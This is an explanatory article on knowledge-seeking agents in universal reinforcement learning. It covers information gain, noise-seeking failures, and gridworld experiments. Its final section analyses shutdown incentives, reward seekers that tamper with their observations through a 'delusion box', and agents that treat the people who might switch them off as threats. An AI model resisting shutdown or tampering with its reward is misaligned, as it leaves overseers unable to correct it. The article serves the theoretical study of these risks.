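# What a knowledge-seeking agent does when there is almost nothing left to learn

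## What a knowledge-seeking agent is

A knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of an artificial agent whose only goal is to learn about its environment. It comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act by trial and error. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives a numerical reward after every action and acts to collect as much reward as possible, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent acts only to reduce its own uncertainty. Once it has learned almost everything there is to learn, almost any course of action serves that goal about equally well. This can support opposite conclusions about how safe the agent would be.

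The knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical ideal. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) survey the family of agents it belongs to and stress that these are models of rational behavior, not meant to be efficient or practical algorithms.

### A room with sixteen boxes

Suppose a room contains sixteen boxes, one of which holds a prize. At each step the agent opens one box and looks inside, and then the box falls shut. Opening a box is an action, and what the agent then observes ("prize" or "empty") is a percept. The environment is whatever turns actions into percepts, in this case the room. A history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. "Open box 1 forever" is a policy. So is "open the boxes in order until the prize turns up, then keep opening that one."

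The agent does not know which of sixteen possible rooms it is in, one for each place where the prize could be. Together these form the model class, the set of possible environments from which the agent is trying to identify the real one. The theory assumes that the real one is in the set. Each environment in the class, usually written ν, assigns a probability to every percept, given the history and the action. In the room these probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the environments are deterministic. An environment with any probabilities between 0 and 1 is stochastic.

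A class of sixteen environments is small. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a class that contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below. The definitions that follow don't depend on the size of the class.

Before the first step the agent has a prior, a probability w(ν) for each member of the class. With no reason to favor any box, each hypothesis gets 1/16. (Leike and Hutter's prior instead favors simple environments: it halves the weight for every extra bit in the shortest program.) To predict a percept e, the agent averages the predictions of all hypotheses by their weights:

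ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

This average is the mixture. If the agent opens box 1, the mixture gives "prize" a probability of 1/16 and "empty" 15/16. When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by ν(e)/ξ(e), so hypotheses that predicted the percept better than average gain weight and the others lose it. If box 1 is empty, the weight of the first hypothesis drops to zero and the weight of each of the other fifteen rises from 1/16 to 1/15. The new weights are the posterior, and the agent starts the next step with them.

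### Information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is:

H(w) = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν)

For the sixteen boxes, the entropy is 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the prize if each question halves the remaining boxes. Once the agent has located the prize, the entropy is zero.

Information gain is the amount by which a percept reduces entropy. If the agent opens box 1 and finds the prize, entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, so the gain is 4 bits. If the box is empty, fifteen equally likely possibilities remain, entropy is log₂ 15 ≈ 3.907 bits, and the gain is about 0.093 bits. The agent must choose before it knows the outcome, so it uses the expected gain, which is 1/16 × 4 + 15/16 × 0.093, or about 0.34 bits.

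There is a second way to reach the same number, and it shows better where information comes from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far the predictions of one hypothesis lie from those of the mixture:

KL(ν‖ξ) = Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e)/ξ(e)], summed over percepts

The expected information gain equals the average of these divergences, weighted by the agent's current posterior, a result that Aslanides and colleagues credit to Tor Lattimore's work of 2013. The proof is short. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of a hypothesis's new weight is log w(ν) + log [ν(e)/ξ(e)]. A hypothesis ν and a percept e occur together with probability w(ν)ν(e). Averaging the new entropy over all such pairs gives

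expected entropy afterwards = H(w) − Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ)

and subtracting this from H(w) leaves Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ). The weights here are those the agent holds just before the percept arrives. In the room, the hypothesis "box 1" is certain of a prize to which the mixture gives 1/16, a divergence of 4 bits. Each of the other fifteen is certain of an empty box to which the mixture gives 15/16, a divergence of 0.093 bits. The weighted average is again 0.34.

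An action is informative exactly to the extent that the agent's remaining hypotheses disagree about its result. When they all make the same prediction, every divergence is zero, and so is the expected information gain.

The expected gain is never negative, because a divergence is never negative, but entropy can still rise after a particular percept. Suppose the agent gives box 1 a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other fifteen boxes. Its entropy is then 0.86 bits. If it opens box 1 and finds nothing, the other fifteen boxes become equally likely and its entropy rises to 3.91 bits. By the definition above, the agent has "gained" −3.05 bits, although it has learned that box 1 is empty. The expected gain before it opened the box was still positive (0.47 bits), because a 0.9 chance of gaining 0.86 bits outweighed a 0.1 chance of losing 3.05 bits.

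Some authors avoid the oddity by defining the gain slightly differently. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) defines it as the divergence of the new belief from the old one. In the skewed example, this gives 3.32 bits for the empty box and 0.15 bits for the prize. The average is again 0.47 bits. The two definitions always give the same expected gain, so an agent that chooses by expected gain will make the same choices under either.

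### Value, horizon and the choice of an action

An agent that looked only one step ahead would miss information that takes several steps to reach. If the boxes were behind a door, opening the door would be the right first move even though it would yield no information in itself. The theory therefore assigns values to whole policies. The value of a policy at a given history is the information the agent expects to gain by following that policy from then on. The agent takes this expectation under its own mixture because it has no better way to predict the future.

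How far ahead the sum runs is a choice. Leike and Hutter stop it at a fixed last step, the agent's horizon or lifetime, and count every bit up to that point equally. The gains then telescope, so their sum is the entropy now minus the entropy at the horizon. Aslanides and colleagues let the sum run forever but multiply each term by a discount, a weight that shrinks with distance fast enough that the weights have a finite total. This sum still has an effective horizon, the number of steps after which at most a small fraction of the total weight remains. If each step's weight is 0.9 times the previous one, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the total weight.

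In the room, without discounting, the policy of opening box 1 forever has a value of 0.34 bits at any horizon, because every look after the first is perfectly predictable. Opening a new box each time has a value of 2.5 bits over eight steps and the full 4 bits over fifteen.

The remaining value at a given history is the highest value that any policy achieves from there, which is the most information the agent can still expect to gain. At each step the agent computes, for every action, the value of taking it and then continuing optimally, and takes an action with the highest value. Several actions can tie. At the start, all sixteen boxes are worth exactly the same, so the goal of learning gives no reason to prefer one. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) specifies in a footnote that ties are broken lexicographically, by taking whichever action comes first in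 a fixed order.

For large model classes, even finding the best action is out of reach. Leike and Hutter proved that, for their universal class, a program can approach a near-optimal policy, one whose value is within some small amount ε of the best. The program's answers eventually settle on the right one, though no one can tell when they have. For an exactly optimal policy, they could prove only a weaker result. It places the policy at a level of difficulty that no ordinary program can approach even in this sense, and they expected that the result could not be improved. If they are right, any knowledge-seeking agent built for so general a class will be near-optimal at best.

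### Origins and motives

The idea of rewarding an agent for what it learns is older than the universal theory, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* traces it to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995. The knowledge-seeking agent in its present form goes back to a paper by Ring and Orseau, who asked what intelligent agents would do if they could tamper with their own senses. They imagined a "delusion box" that replaces observations from the environment with whatever the agent has programmed it to show. An agent that seeks reward programs the box to display the maximum reward forever. An agent that seeks a goal defined by observations also uses the box, as does an agent that seeks to predict correctly, which feeds itself a sequence simple enough to predict without error.

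The fourth agent Ring and Orseau considered was the knowledge-seeking one. Its utility at any moment is minus the total prior weight of the environments still consistent with its history, so it does best by ruling out as much as possible. Only its utility at a fixed distance in the future counts. Such an agent has little use for the delusion box, because playing with it can rule out the environments that contain no box but can't distinguish among those that do. To learn more, the agent has to look at what lies behind the box. Ring and Orseau offered this as an argument, not a theorem, for an idealized version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it plans. They expected the learning version to behave similarly.

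In the same year, Orseau (2011) developed the agent in its own right in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent, which weighs all computable environments by their simplicity. Orseau argued that AIXI is not fully autonomous because it needs a "teacher" to define its rewards. His own agent needs no teacher, and he placed it "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI." Solomonoff induction is the corresponding ideal of pure prediction, which predicts a sequence without ever acting. He proved that the agent's performance converges to the best possible for certain choices of horizon.

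Knowledge-seeking agents were also attractive for a technical reason. They avoid the conflict between exploring and exploiting, because exploring gives them the knowledge they value. A reward-seeking agent has to divide its time between exploiting the sources of reward it knows and exploring for better ones. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that exploration gives up rewards the agent could have now and may lead it somewhere from which it cannot recover, but may also lead to more reward later, and that in general it is unclear how to strike the balance. In some environments, AIXI stops exploring too soon.

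Orseau returned to the delusion box in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. He argued that rewards are easy to fake, but "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment." An agent cannot plant new knowledge for itself to find, since it already knows what it would be planting. The definition of expected gain supports this. If the agent fixes in advance what it will observe, every hypothesis predicts that observation equally well, so all the divergences are zero and so is the expected gain. An agent rewarded for seeing a prize might be satisfied with a picture of the prize painted on its own camera lens, but the picture would not help an agent that is trying to find out which box the prize is in.

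Orseau thought that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, but he was not completely sure. The argument also relies on the agent's record of its own history being safe. In the same interview, he pointed out that a real machine's memory is part of the world, where other things can alter it, and that an agent would find such changes hard to detect.

### Noise

The 2011 agent was designed for deterministic environments. Orseau himself noted that in a stochastic one it could treat noise as information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever." He conceded that one could well call this self-delusion, which the agent was supposed to be free of.

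The 2011 agent goes wrong if the room also contains a television. At each step the agent can watch it instead of opening a box, and it shows one of 256 equally likely patterns, whichever box holds the prize. The agent is entropy-seeking, which means it values percepts to which its mixture gave a low probability. In one standard version, the expected value of an action is the entropy of the mixture's prediction. This is 0.34 bits for a box and 8 bits for the television, which stays at 8 bits however often the agent watches it. Over fifteen steps the television is worth 120 bits and the boxes 4, so the agent never opens a box.

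The information-gain version of the agent gives the television a value of zero. All sixteen hypotheses assign 1/256 to each pattern, the mixture does too, and no divergence is left. A general identity lies behind the example. The entropy of the mixture's prediction splits into two parts:

entropy of the prediction = Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ) + Σ w(ν) H(ν)

where H(ν) is the entropy of the percept under hypothesis ν. The first part is the expected information gain. The second is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. In a deterministic environment the second part is zero, and seeking entropy is the same thing as seeking information. In a stochastic one the entropy seeker pursues the sum, and a good source of noise will beat any source of knowledge.

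The information-gain agent ignores the television only because its hypotheses all assign the same probabilities to what the screen will show. If only some of them implied that the screen favors certain patterns, the agent would learn from watching, and would watch until it had more or less settled whether it did.

Unassigned probability, like noise, can mislead an entropy seeker. Leike and Hutter describe a case in which each hypothesis leaves some probability unassigned to allow for the environment ending. One action would tell two hypotheses apart but produces a percept with probability only 0.1. The other produces the same percept under both hypotheses, with probability 0.5. The entropy formula gives the first action a score of 0.43 and the second 0.5, so the agent takes the second and learns nothing. Rescaling the mixture's probabilities so that they add up to one fixes the problem in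 this case.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-gain version, called KL-KSA after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and showed that it does not mistake noise for information and avoids traps it could never leave. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared the agents in a simulated maze with a source of noise. Two entropy-seeking agents got stuck on the noise and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored normally. The definitions predict this result, though one small maze is a weak test.

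The 2013 paper also proved that KL-KSA learns the true environment well enough to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, whereas AIXI in general learns only how well its own policy does. Once KL-KSA has found the prize in the room with the television, it has nothing left to learn. All its weight rests on a single hypothesis, so every action in the room, including watching the screen, has a value of exactly zero. An entropy-seeking agent that has found the prize still values watching the screen at 8 bits a step, for as long as it runs.

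## Why almost every policy becomes nearly optimal

An agent that has found the prize among the sixteen boxes values every action at exactly zero, because it has nothing left to learn. Few environments let an agent learn everything about them, but any knowledge-seeking agent whose prior has finite entropy will approach this state. The entropy limits how much the agent can ever expect to learn, and once little of that remains, no policy can be much better than another. Both steps follow from the definitions and don't depend on how safe such an agent would be.

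### The entropy limit

Let H₀ be the entropy of the prior and Hₙ the entropy of the agent's beliefs after n steps. Because the gains telescope, whatever policy the agent follows,

expected total gain = H₀ − E[Hₙ] ≤ H₀

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. It holds for every n, so the agent can't expect to gain more than H₀ even over an infinite life. The limit is 4 bits in the room with the boxes. Discounting can't raise the total, because each step's expected gain is at least zero and each weight is at most 1. The same argument applies from any later history, with the agent's current entropy in place of H₀.

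*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* writes the knowledge-seeking agent's value as the mutual information between future observations and the environment. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It can't exceed the entropy of either, so the agent's value has the same limit. The chain rule splits the information in a sequence of percepts into the gain at each step, conditional on the percepts before it.

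Published proofs already use this limit. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that mostly pursues reward but sometimes explores by following "expeditions", plans of a fixed number of steps chosen for the information they are expected to yield. The agent is less likely to follow an expedition when it expects to learn less from it. A prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the expected gain goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proves the same bound for an agent that explores by letting a human mentor control an episode.

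The limit assumes that the prior has finite entropy, so it does not apply to priors with infinite entropy. Cohen and colleagues satisfied this assumption by making their prior fall off slightly faster with complexity than the usual one does.

The limit also depends on KL-KSA seeking information about which environment it is in, a question with one fixed answer. An agent could instead value what it learns about the current state of a changing world. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die, which yields such an agent ln 6 nats (about 2.6 bits) at every throw, so the agent can "camp" on it forever. KL-KSA gets nothing from the same die once all its remaining hypotheses agree that the die is fair.

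A discounted agent will also use up most of its information within a bounded number of steps. Suppose each step's weight is γ times the one before. The gain from a given step counts in full toward the remaining value just before that step, at γ toward the remaining value one step earlier, at γ² a step before that, and so on. Altogether it counts at most 1/(1 − γ) times. The remaining values over the agent's whole life therefore have an expected sum of at most H₀/(1 − γ), and the expected number of steps at which the remaining value exceeds some small amount ε is at most

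H₀ / ((1 − γ) ε)

With H₀ = 4 bits, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 bits, this comes to 4,000 steps. The bound is very loose, since fifteen openings are enough to remove all uncertainty about the room. But it covers every model class with 4 bits of prior entropy, if the agent follows its own best policy. The expectation is calculated under the agent's prior. If the true environment has prior weight 1/16, the true expected number could be up to sixteen times as large, or 64,000 steps. That is still finite, and the remaining value still goes to zero.

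### From little information to near-optimality

The second step is shorter. No policy has a negative value, because no step has a negative expected gain. By definition, no policy is worth more than the remaining value. So at any history, for every policy π,

0 ≤ value of π ≤ remaining value

If the remaining value is at most ε, the values of any two policies differ by at most ε, so every policy is within ε of the best one. This includes standing still forever, opening the same box forever, and following a plan somebody else wrote for another purpose. The agent's late life is the period in which the remaining value is close to zero.

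Learning doesn't generally make almost every policy nearly optimal for a reward-seeking agent. Once it has learned where the reward is, it can tell good policies from bad ones better than ever. The closest parallel is a trap, a situation the agent can't leave and where its actions make no difference. Aslanides points out that once a reward-seeking agent is in a trap, every policy is optimal because none can outperform any other. A knowledge seeker with almost nothing left to learn is in nearly the same position, even though it can still move around and change things.

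An agent that computes values exactly will still choose a policy with a higher value over one with a lower value, even if the difference is smaller than ε. The result only bounds how much value the agent would lose by choosing the other policy.

A small remaining value guarantees indifference between policies, but the agent is also indifferent when it would gain the same information whatever it did. Suppose a bell in the room will either ring at noon or stay silent, the agent gives each outcome a probability of one half, and it would hear the bell from anywhere. The remaining value is 1 bit, but every policy collects that bit, so the agent has no more reason to prefer one policy than if it had nothing left to learn.

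### Indifference with questions still open

The remaining value can't exceed the agent's entropy, but it can be much lower. Suppose boxes 15 and 16 are nailed shut. If the agent opens the other fourteen and finds nothing, the prize is equally likely to be in either nailed box. The agent still has 1 bit of entropy, but no action can reduce it, so every policy is worth zero. Under the agent's prior, this outcome had a 1/8 chance, so the room was worth 3.875 bits to it at the start instead of 4.

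A lemma by Cohen and colleagues extends the divergence formula from a single percept to a whole expedition. An expedition therefore has zero value exactly when all the remaining hypotheses assign the same probabilities to every sequence of percepts it could produce. Late life begins when no available policy can distinguish the remaining hypotheses, however many there are.

This is the normal outcome in large model classes. Aslanides notes that in the most general classes the agent's beliefs can't converge on a single hypothesis, because there will always be some it can't falsify. His example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent can test that hypothesis once Tuesday has passed, but there is a similar one for every later date.

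Late life also depends on the hypotheses the agent started with, because the derivation uses only the agent's beliefs and not the real environment. If the room had a hidden seventeenth box and no hypothesis in the model class included it, the agent would be certain of every prediction after finding the prize and would assign no value to searching for a hidden box. An agent with a narrow model class can therefore reach late life early and wrongly conclude that it has nothing left to learn.

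### How the remaining value runs out

In the room, where every box opens and nothing is noisy, learning ends abruptly. If n boxes could still hold the prize and the agent has time to finish the search, the remaining value is log₂ n bits. Repeatedly opening a box it knows to be empty has zero value, so the remaining value is also the difference in value between the best and worst policies.

| Boxes that could hold the prize | Remaining value (bits) | Expected gain from opening one of them (bits) |
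|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total left to learn falls while the value of the next opening rises. The first opening is worth about 0.34 bits because the box is probably empty, and one empty box out of sixteen rules out little. When only two boxes remain, the next opening is worth a full bit because it settles which one holds the prize. The agent's preference for its best next action over its worst therefore grows until the agent knows where the prize is, then disappears. Finding out takes 8.4 openings on average, but in one room out of sixteen the first box holds the prize, and every later action is worth nothing.

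When observations are noisy, the agent runs out of things to learn gradually. Suppose it has narrowed the prize down to two boxes that it can't open, and it has a sensor that indicates the right box with probability 0.8. Each reading multiplies the odds in favor of the indicated box by four. If the agent starts at even odds and gets five more readings for one box than for the other, the odds for that box rise to 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 0.999.

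The entropy of a 0.999 to 0.001 posterior is

0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) + 0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) ≈ 0.011 bits

No two policies can differ in value by more than the remaining entropy, over any horizon and with any sensor. One reading was worth 0.28 bits at even odds but is now worth about 0.0012 bits, and ignoring the sensor is worth zero. With a lead of ten readings, the entropy is down to about 0.00002 bits. It never reaches zero, because noisy readings can't completely rule out either box.

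This kind of late life can also end. If the agent has settled on the wrong box and keeps reading the sensor, contrary readings will accumulate, its entropy will climb back toward 1 bit, and some policies will again be clearly better than others. At odds of 1,024 to 1, the agent estimates a chance of about 1 in 500 that further readings will ever bring it back to even odds. It now loses almost nothing by no longer using the sensor, but if it stops, it won't find out whether it settled on the wrong box.

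### Early indifference from a short horizon

An agent can also reach this state when it still has almost everything to learn. Suppose the sixteen boxes stand at the end of a corridor eight steps long and the agent plans six steps ahead. No policy opens a box within six steps, so every policy has a value of zero, although the agent's entropy is still 4 bits. The agent has no reason to walk toward the boxes until it happens to wander close enough to open one within six steps.

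Discounting has a similar but weaker effect on distant information. At a weight of 0.99 per step, information 500 steps away counts for less than 0.7% of its full value, so the agent values the 4 bits in the boxes at no more than about 0.026 bits. With a fixed lifetime, an agent whose last step is six steps away is in the same position as a planner with a horizon of six, however much it could have learned in a longer life. Leike and Hutter allow the last step to depend on the current one, which avoids this problem by letting the horizon move ahead with the agent.

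Short horizons are hard to avoid in practice because planning takes a lot of computation. Aslanides and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so an agent would have to plan about 460 steps ahead to cover 99% of the total weight. They had enough computing power to plan only six steps ahead, which covers about 6% of the weight. They acknowledge that this makes their agents short-sighted, with policies that can be suboptimal and highly random.

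Aslanides had encountered a version of this problem when choosing a model class. In one candidate, the agent knew the layout of a maze but not its own starting position. It could work that out within a few steps, after which it had no incentive to explore. A reward-seeking agent would then fail to find any reward beyond its planning horizon. He chose a different class, partly because agents in this one ran out of things to learn too soon.

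### The gridworld simulation

Aslanides's thesis, finished in October 2016, describes what happened when a simulated knowledge seeker ran out of things to learn. The environment was a maze on a 10 by 10 grid of tiles, with a single reward dispenser. At each step the agent could move in one of four directions or stand still. It then observed which neighboring tiles were walls and received a number as its reward. The dispenser gave a large reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent stood on it, and otherwise looked exactly like an empty tile. The knowledge seeker placed no value on the large reward itself, but receiving one allowed it to learn where the dispenser was.

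Aslanides ran each type of agent 50 times in the same maze, for 200 steps per run. The agents planned six steps ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulated 600 possible futures to estimate the value of each action. He scored the agents by the percentage of reachable tiles they had visited by the end.

He gave the knowledge seeker two different models of the maze. In the first, the agent knew the layout, that there was exactly one dispenser, and how often it gave a reward. The only unknown was the dispenser's location, so there was one hypothesis for each tile that wasn't a wall, and at most 6.6 bits to learn. Each visit to a tile that gave no reward cut the odds that the dispenser was there by a factor of four. After four such visits, the agent was more than 99% sure that the tile was empty, but it could never be certain, much as with the noisy sensor. A single reward was conclusive,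 because it had zero probability under every other hypothesis, and the agent's entropy then dropped to zero.

From then on, Aslanides reports, every action had zero value, and the agent walked at random because his program broke ties at random. It visited 77.2% of the reachable tiles on average, with a standard deviation of 20.6. He attributes the wide spread to when each agent found the dispenser. Some found it almost at once and wandered for the rest of the run, while others could have explored the whole maze first. A random walk reaches new tiles slowly because it often doubles back.

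In the second model, every tile was a separate unknown. The agent had to learn the layout, the number of dispensers and how often each one gave a reward. Finding one dispenser gave it no information about the tiles it hadn't visited, so it had a reason to keep exploring. It visited 98.8% of the tiles on average, with a standard deviation of 0.93, and had passed 90% after 100 steps. Even at step 200 there was a little left to learn, because after n visits to an empty tile the agent estimated the chance that it was empty at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

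Aslanides also tested two entropy-seeking agents. "Shannon" scores a percept by minus the logarithm of its probability, and "Square" by minus the probability itself.

| Agent | Tiles visited, location model (%) | Tiles visited, independent tiles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (KL-KSA) | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.93 |
| Entropy-seeking (Square) | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking (Shannon) | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

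With the location model, the entropy seekers stayed on the dispenser once they had found it. They were as certain about the maze as KL-KSA, but they still couldn't predict whether the dispenser would dispense a reward at the next step, and nothing else was unpredictable. That noise is worth 0.81 bits a step to the Shannon agent and nothing to KL-KSA. Certainty alone doesn't produce indifference, because all three agents had the same maze, model and final beliefs, and only KL-KSA, which values information gain, had no preference about what to do next.

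The results support the account, with some reservations. Over 50 runs, the gap of 21.6 points between KL-KSA's two scores is far too large to be due to chance. The gap of 11 points between KL-KSA and Square under the location model is a little over two standard errors. Aslanides attributes it at least in part to the random walk, which occasionally reaches new tiles, whereas an agent that stays on the dispenser reaches none. But each score covers all 200 steps, and he gives no separate figures for the period after the dispenser was found, so the scores can't show how much of the exploration was deliberate and how much was wandering.

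The software also saved time by scoring each simulated future on how low the agent's entropy was at each step instead of how much it had fallen. Over a plan of several steps, this also rewards learning sooner. For the model with independent tiles, calculating the exact entropy required too much computation, so Aslanides used an approximation based on each tile's estimated chance of being a dispenser. In the same set of experiments, the entropy seekers collected more reward than an agent designed to maximize reward, which he couldn't explain. He considered whether a bug in the planner was responsible but thought that implausible.

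None of this casts much doubt on the random walk. Aslanides points out that a planner with too few samples can also produce one, because its estimates are mostly chance. But once the agent's entropy is zero, every simulated future gets the same score under either way of scoring, so more samples would make no difference. The peer-reviewed paper that followed in 2017 likewise says that KL-KSA wanders because it has no more information to gain and so breaks ties at random.

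The simulation is much weaker evidence about whether such an agent is safe. Its wandering was harmless, apparently because the maze held nothing it could damage. Aslanides's software can include trap tiles, but he mentions none in this maze, and Aslanides and colleagues list only empty tiles, walls and dispensers. The wandering also depended on how the programmer chose to break ties. Standing still was one of the five actions and was worth exactly as much as the others, so a rule that preferred it in a tie would have produced an agent that found the dispenser and stopped. Neither behavior would be evidence of what the goal of learning favors at that point, because it favors no action over another.

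### Other experiments

In the abstract of the 2013 paper that introduced KL-KSA, Orseau and colleagues describe toy experiments "demonstrating that KL-KSA behaves according to expectation", which leaves open whether any of them ran past the point of full learning. The 2017 paper follows a knowledge seeker with the independent-tile model to step 440. By then it had discovered more than 90% of its maze but was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, so that run didn't reach full learning. Direct evidence about a pure knowledge seeker late in its life seems to come only from Aslanides's software.

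Most later work gives the agent something to pursue besides information. Cohen and colleagues also tested their agent in gridworlds, but it returns to seeking reward as the information runs out. The agent in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) is closer to KL-KSA because it has no external reward. It maximizes information gain minus a penalty for noise, so it prefers actions with predictable results. According to a proposition in the paper, once the agent's model matches the environment, the information term vanishes and only the noise penalty ranks the actions. KL-KSA has no second term, so its definition doesn't rank the actions at all at that point.

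## The view that a finished learner is harmless

The case for calling a finished learner harmless is that a knowledge-seeking agent with nothing left to learn has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it has no reason to do harm. It gains nothing by staying switched on, gathering resources or controlling anyone. Without a goal, it is also unlikely to complete by chance the many steps that serious harm would take.

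No published work seems to defend the view in full. Ring and Orseau come closest. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence because it does not deceive itself about the world, but they did not discuss what it would do when it had finished learning.

### What shutdown costs the agent

Staying switched on helps an agent pursue almost any goal, including seeking knowledge while it still has something to learn. Ring and Orseau expected a knowledge-seeking agent to protect its program from changes, because a damaged program could no longer choose its actions intelligently. They thought the threat of death would make the agent "somewhat more timorous".

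The definitions show how much survival is worth to it. Suppose that after shutdown the agent never acts again and receives the same blank percept at every step. All its hypotheses predict the blank, so every divergence is zero and shutdown has a value of zero. Staying on is worth the remaining value, V\*. Therefore

cost of shutdown = V\* − 0 = V\*

The agent values only future gains in knowledge, so what it already knows does not affect how much it loses by being shut down. In the room with the boxes, the agent loses 4 bits if it is shut down immediately at the start, 1 bit if two boxes could still hold the prize, and nothing once it has found the prize. Advance warning reduces the loss. With eight boxes left to check, the agent loses 3 bits if it is shut down immediately, 1.45 bits if it is shut down after three more openings, and nothing after seven.

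An agent has less reason to resist shutdown when it has less left to learn. The previous section's bound on remaining value therefore also limits the expected number of steps at which an agent that discounts the future has more than a small amount to lose from shutdown.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) also arrives at a value of zero for death, but by a different argument. It defines an agent's death as the point at which its environment stops producing percepts, then proves that an agent that maximizes value treats death exactly like a state it can never leave and in which every reward is 0. For a reward-seeking agent, how death compares with other outcomes therefore depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best if they run from −1 to 0, so subtracting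 1 from every reward can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

Information gain is zero when an agent learns nothing, and the expected gain is never negative. A knowledge seeker therefore never does better by shutting down than by carrying on, and it never loses more than V\*. This depends on scoring the agent on gains. If its score at each step were instead minus its current entropy, the score would be negative until the agent was certain, so the agent would prefer death to remaining uncertain if death counted as zero.

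Martin and his co-authors also proved that an agent that knows its environment and receives no negative rewards will never choose certain death. Their proof excludes the case in which every available action has a value of zero, on the grounds that the agent then has "no interesting decision" to make. A finished knowledge seeker falls into this excluded case because it knows its environment and every action, including the fatal one, is worth zero to it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that it would avoid shutdown.

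The same reasoning covers resources and influence. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, both nailed shut, and a crowbar is in the next room. The crowbar is worth up to 1 bit to the agent because the agent can use it to find out which box holds the prize. The remaining value already includes this information, since "fetch the crowbar, then open a box" is one of the agent's available policies. If the remaining value is zero over the agent's whole horizon, then no tool, computer or helper it could obtain would let it learn anything more.

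### An agent whose stake never runs down

Once a reward-seeking agent in Aslanides's maze is standing on the dispenser, it expects 75 points per step for as long as it stays there. At a discount of 0.99, that future is worth 7,500 points. The agent would lose that much if it were shut down, whether immediately or a million steps later. The knowledge seeker in the same maze has at most 6.6 bits to lose at the start, and nothing to lose once it has found the dispenser.

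*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) shows that reward seekers generally have reason to avoid shutdown. The paper studies environments with finitely many states, each carrying a reward. It considers every way of reassigning those rewards to the states, so that the result doesn't rely on any particular reward function. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on usually gives it many other places to settle. If it must end up either in shutdown or in one of 100 other states, and all the rewards differ, shutdown is the best place to settle in only one out of 101 reassignments on average. More generally, for most reassignments, an agent that maximizes its average reward does best by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conclude that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible."

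Their result does not carry over to a finished knowledge seeker. Information gain is not a fixed reward attached to a state, because the agent learns less from the same observation the second time. When nothing is left to learn, the gain is zero in every state, so reassigning rewards among states changes nothing. The agent's expected total gain can't exceed the entropy of its prior, so over an infinite life its expected average gain per step is zero under every policy. If that average were the measure, a knowledge seeker would have no stake in its survival even before it had learned anything.

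### No reward signal to seize and guard

A second argument concerns what an agent might want to protect. Ring and Orseau's delusion box lets an agent replace its own observations, and a reward-seeking agent uses it to show itself the maximum reward. They calculated that if such an agent expects half the maximum reward without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

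In a second set of arguments, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In their simple case, the only possible change was replacement by a "simpleton" program that would set the box to show zero reward. An optimal reward seeker then receives the maximum reward at every step if and only if its program stays intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. They expected something similar in more realistic cases, and suggested that an agent pursuing a goal defined by its observations might first make itself safe "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment", and only then use the box. People who might switch off or repair such an agent could count as threats.

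A knowledge seeker has no endless supply of reward to protect, and it can't make one because knowledge can't be faked. Ring and Orseau argued that it therefore can't be reduced to a survival agent. They illustrated this with a related agent that scores a point whenever an observation surprises it. That agent needs an intact program to be surprised, but keeping the program intact doesn't guarantee surprises, and once none are left, surviving earns it no more points.

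A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to seek a perfectly predictable life either. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau raised the possibility that an agent that wants to understand everything would walk into a trap where every observation is the same, since it could then predict its future without error. He said that he and his co-authors had shown that the knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to such a move. It would learn nothing in the trap, so it has no reason to make the rest of the world more predictable for its own sake.

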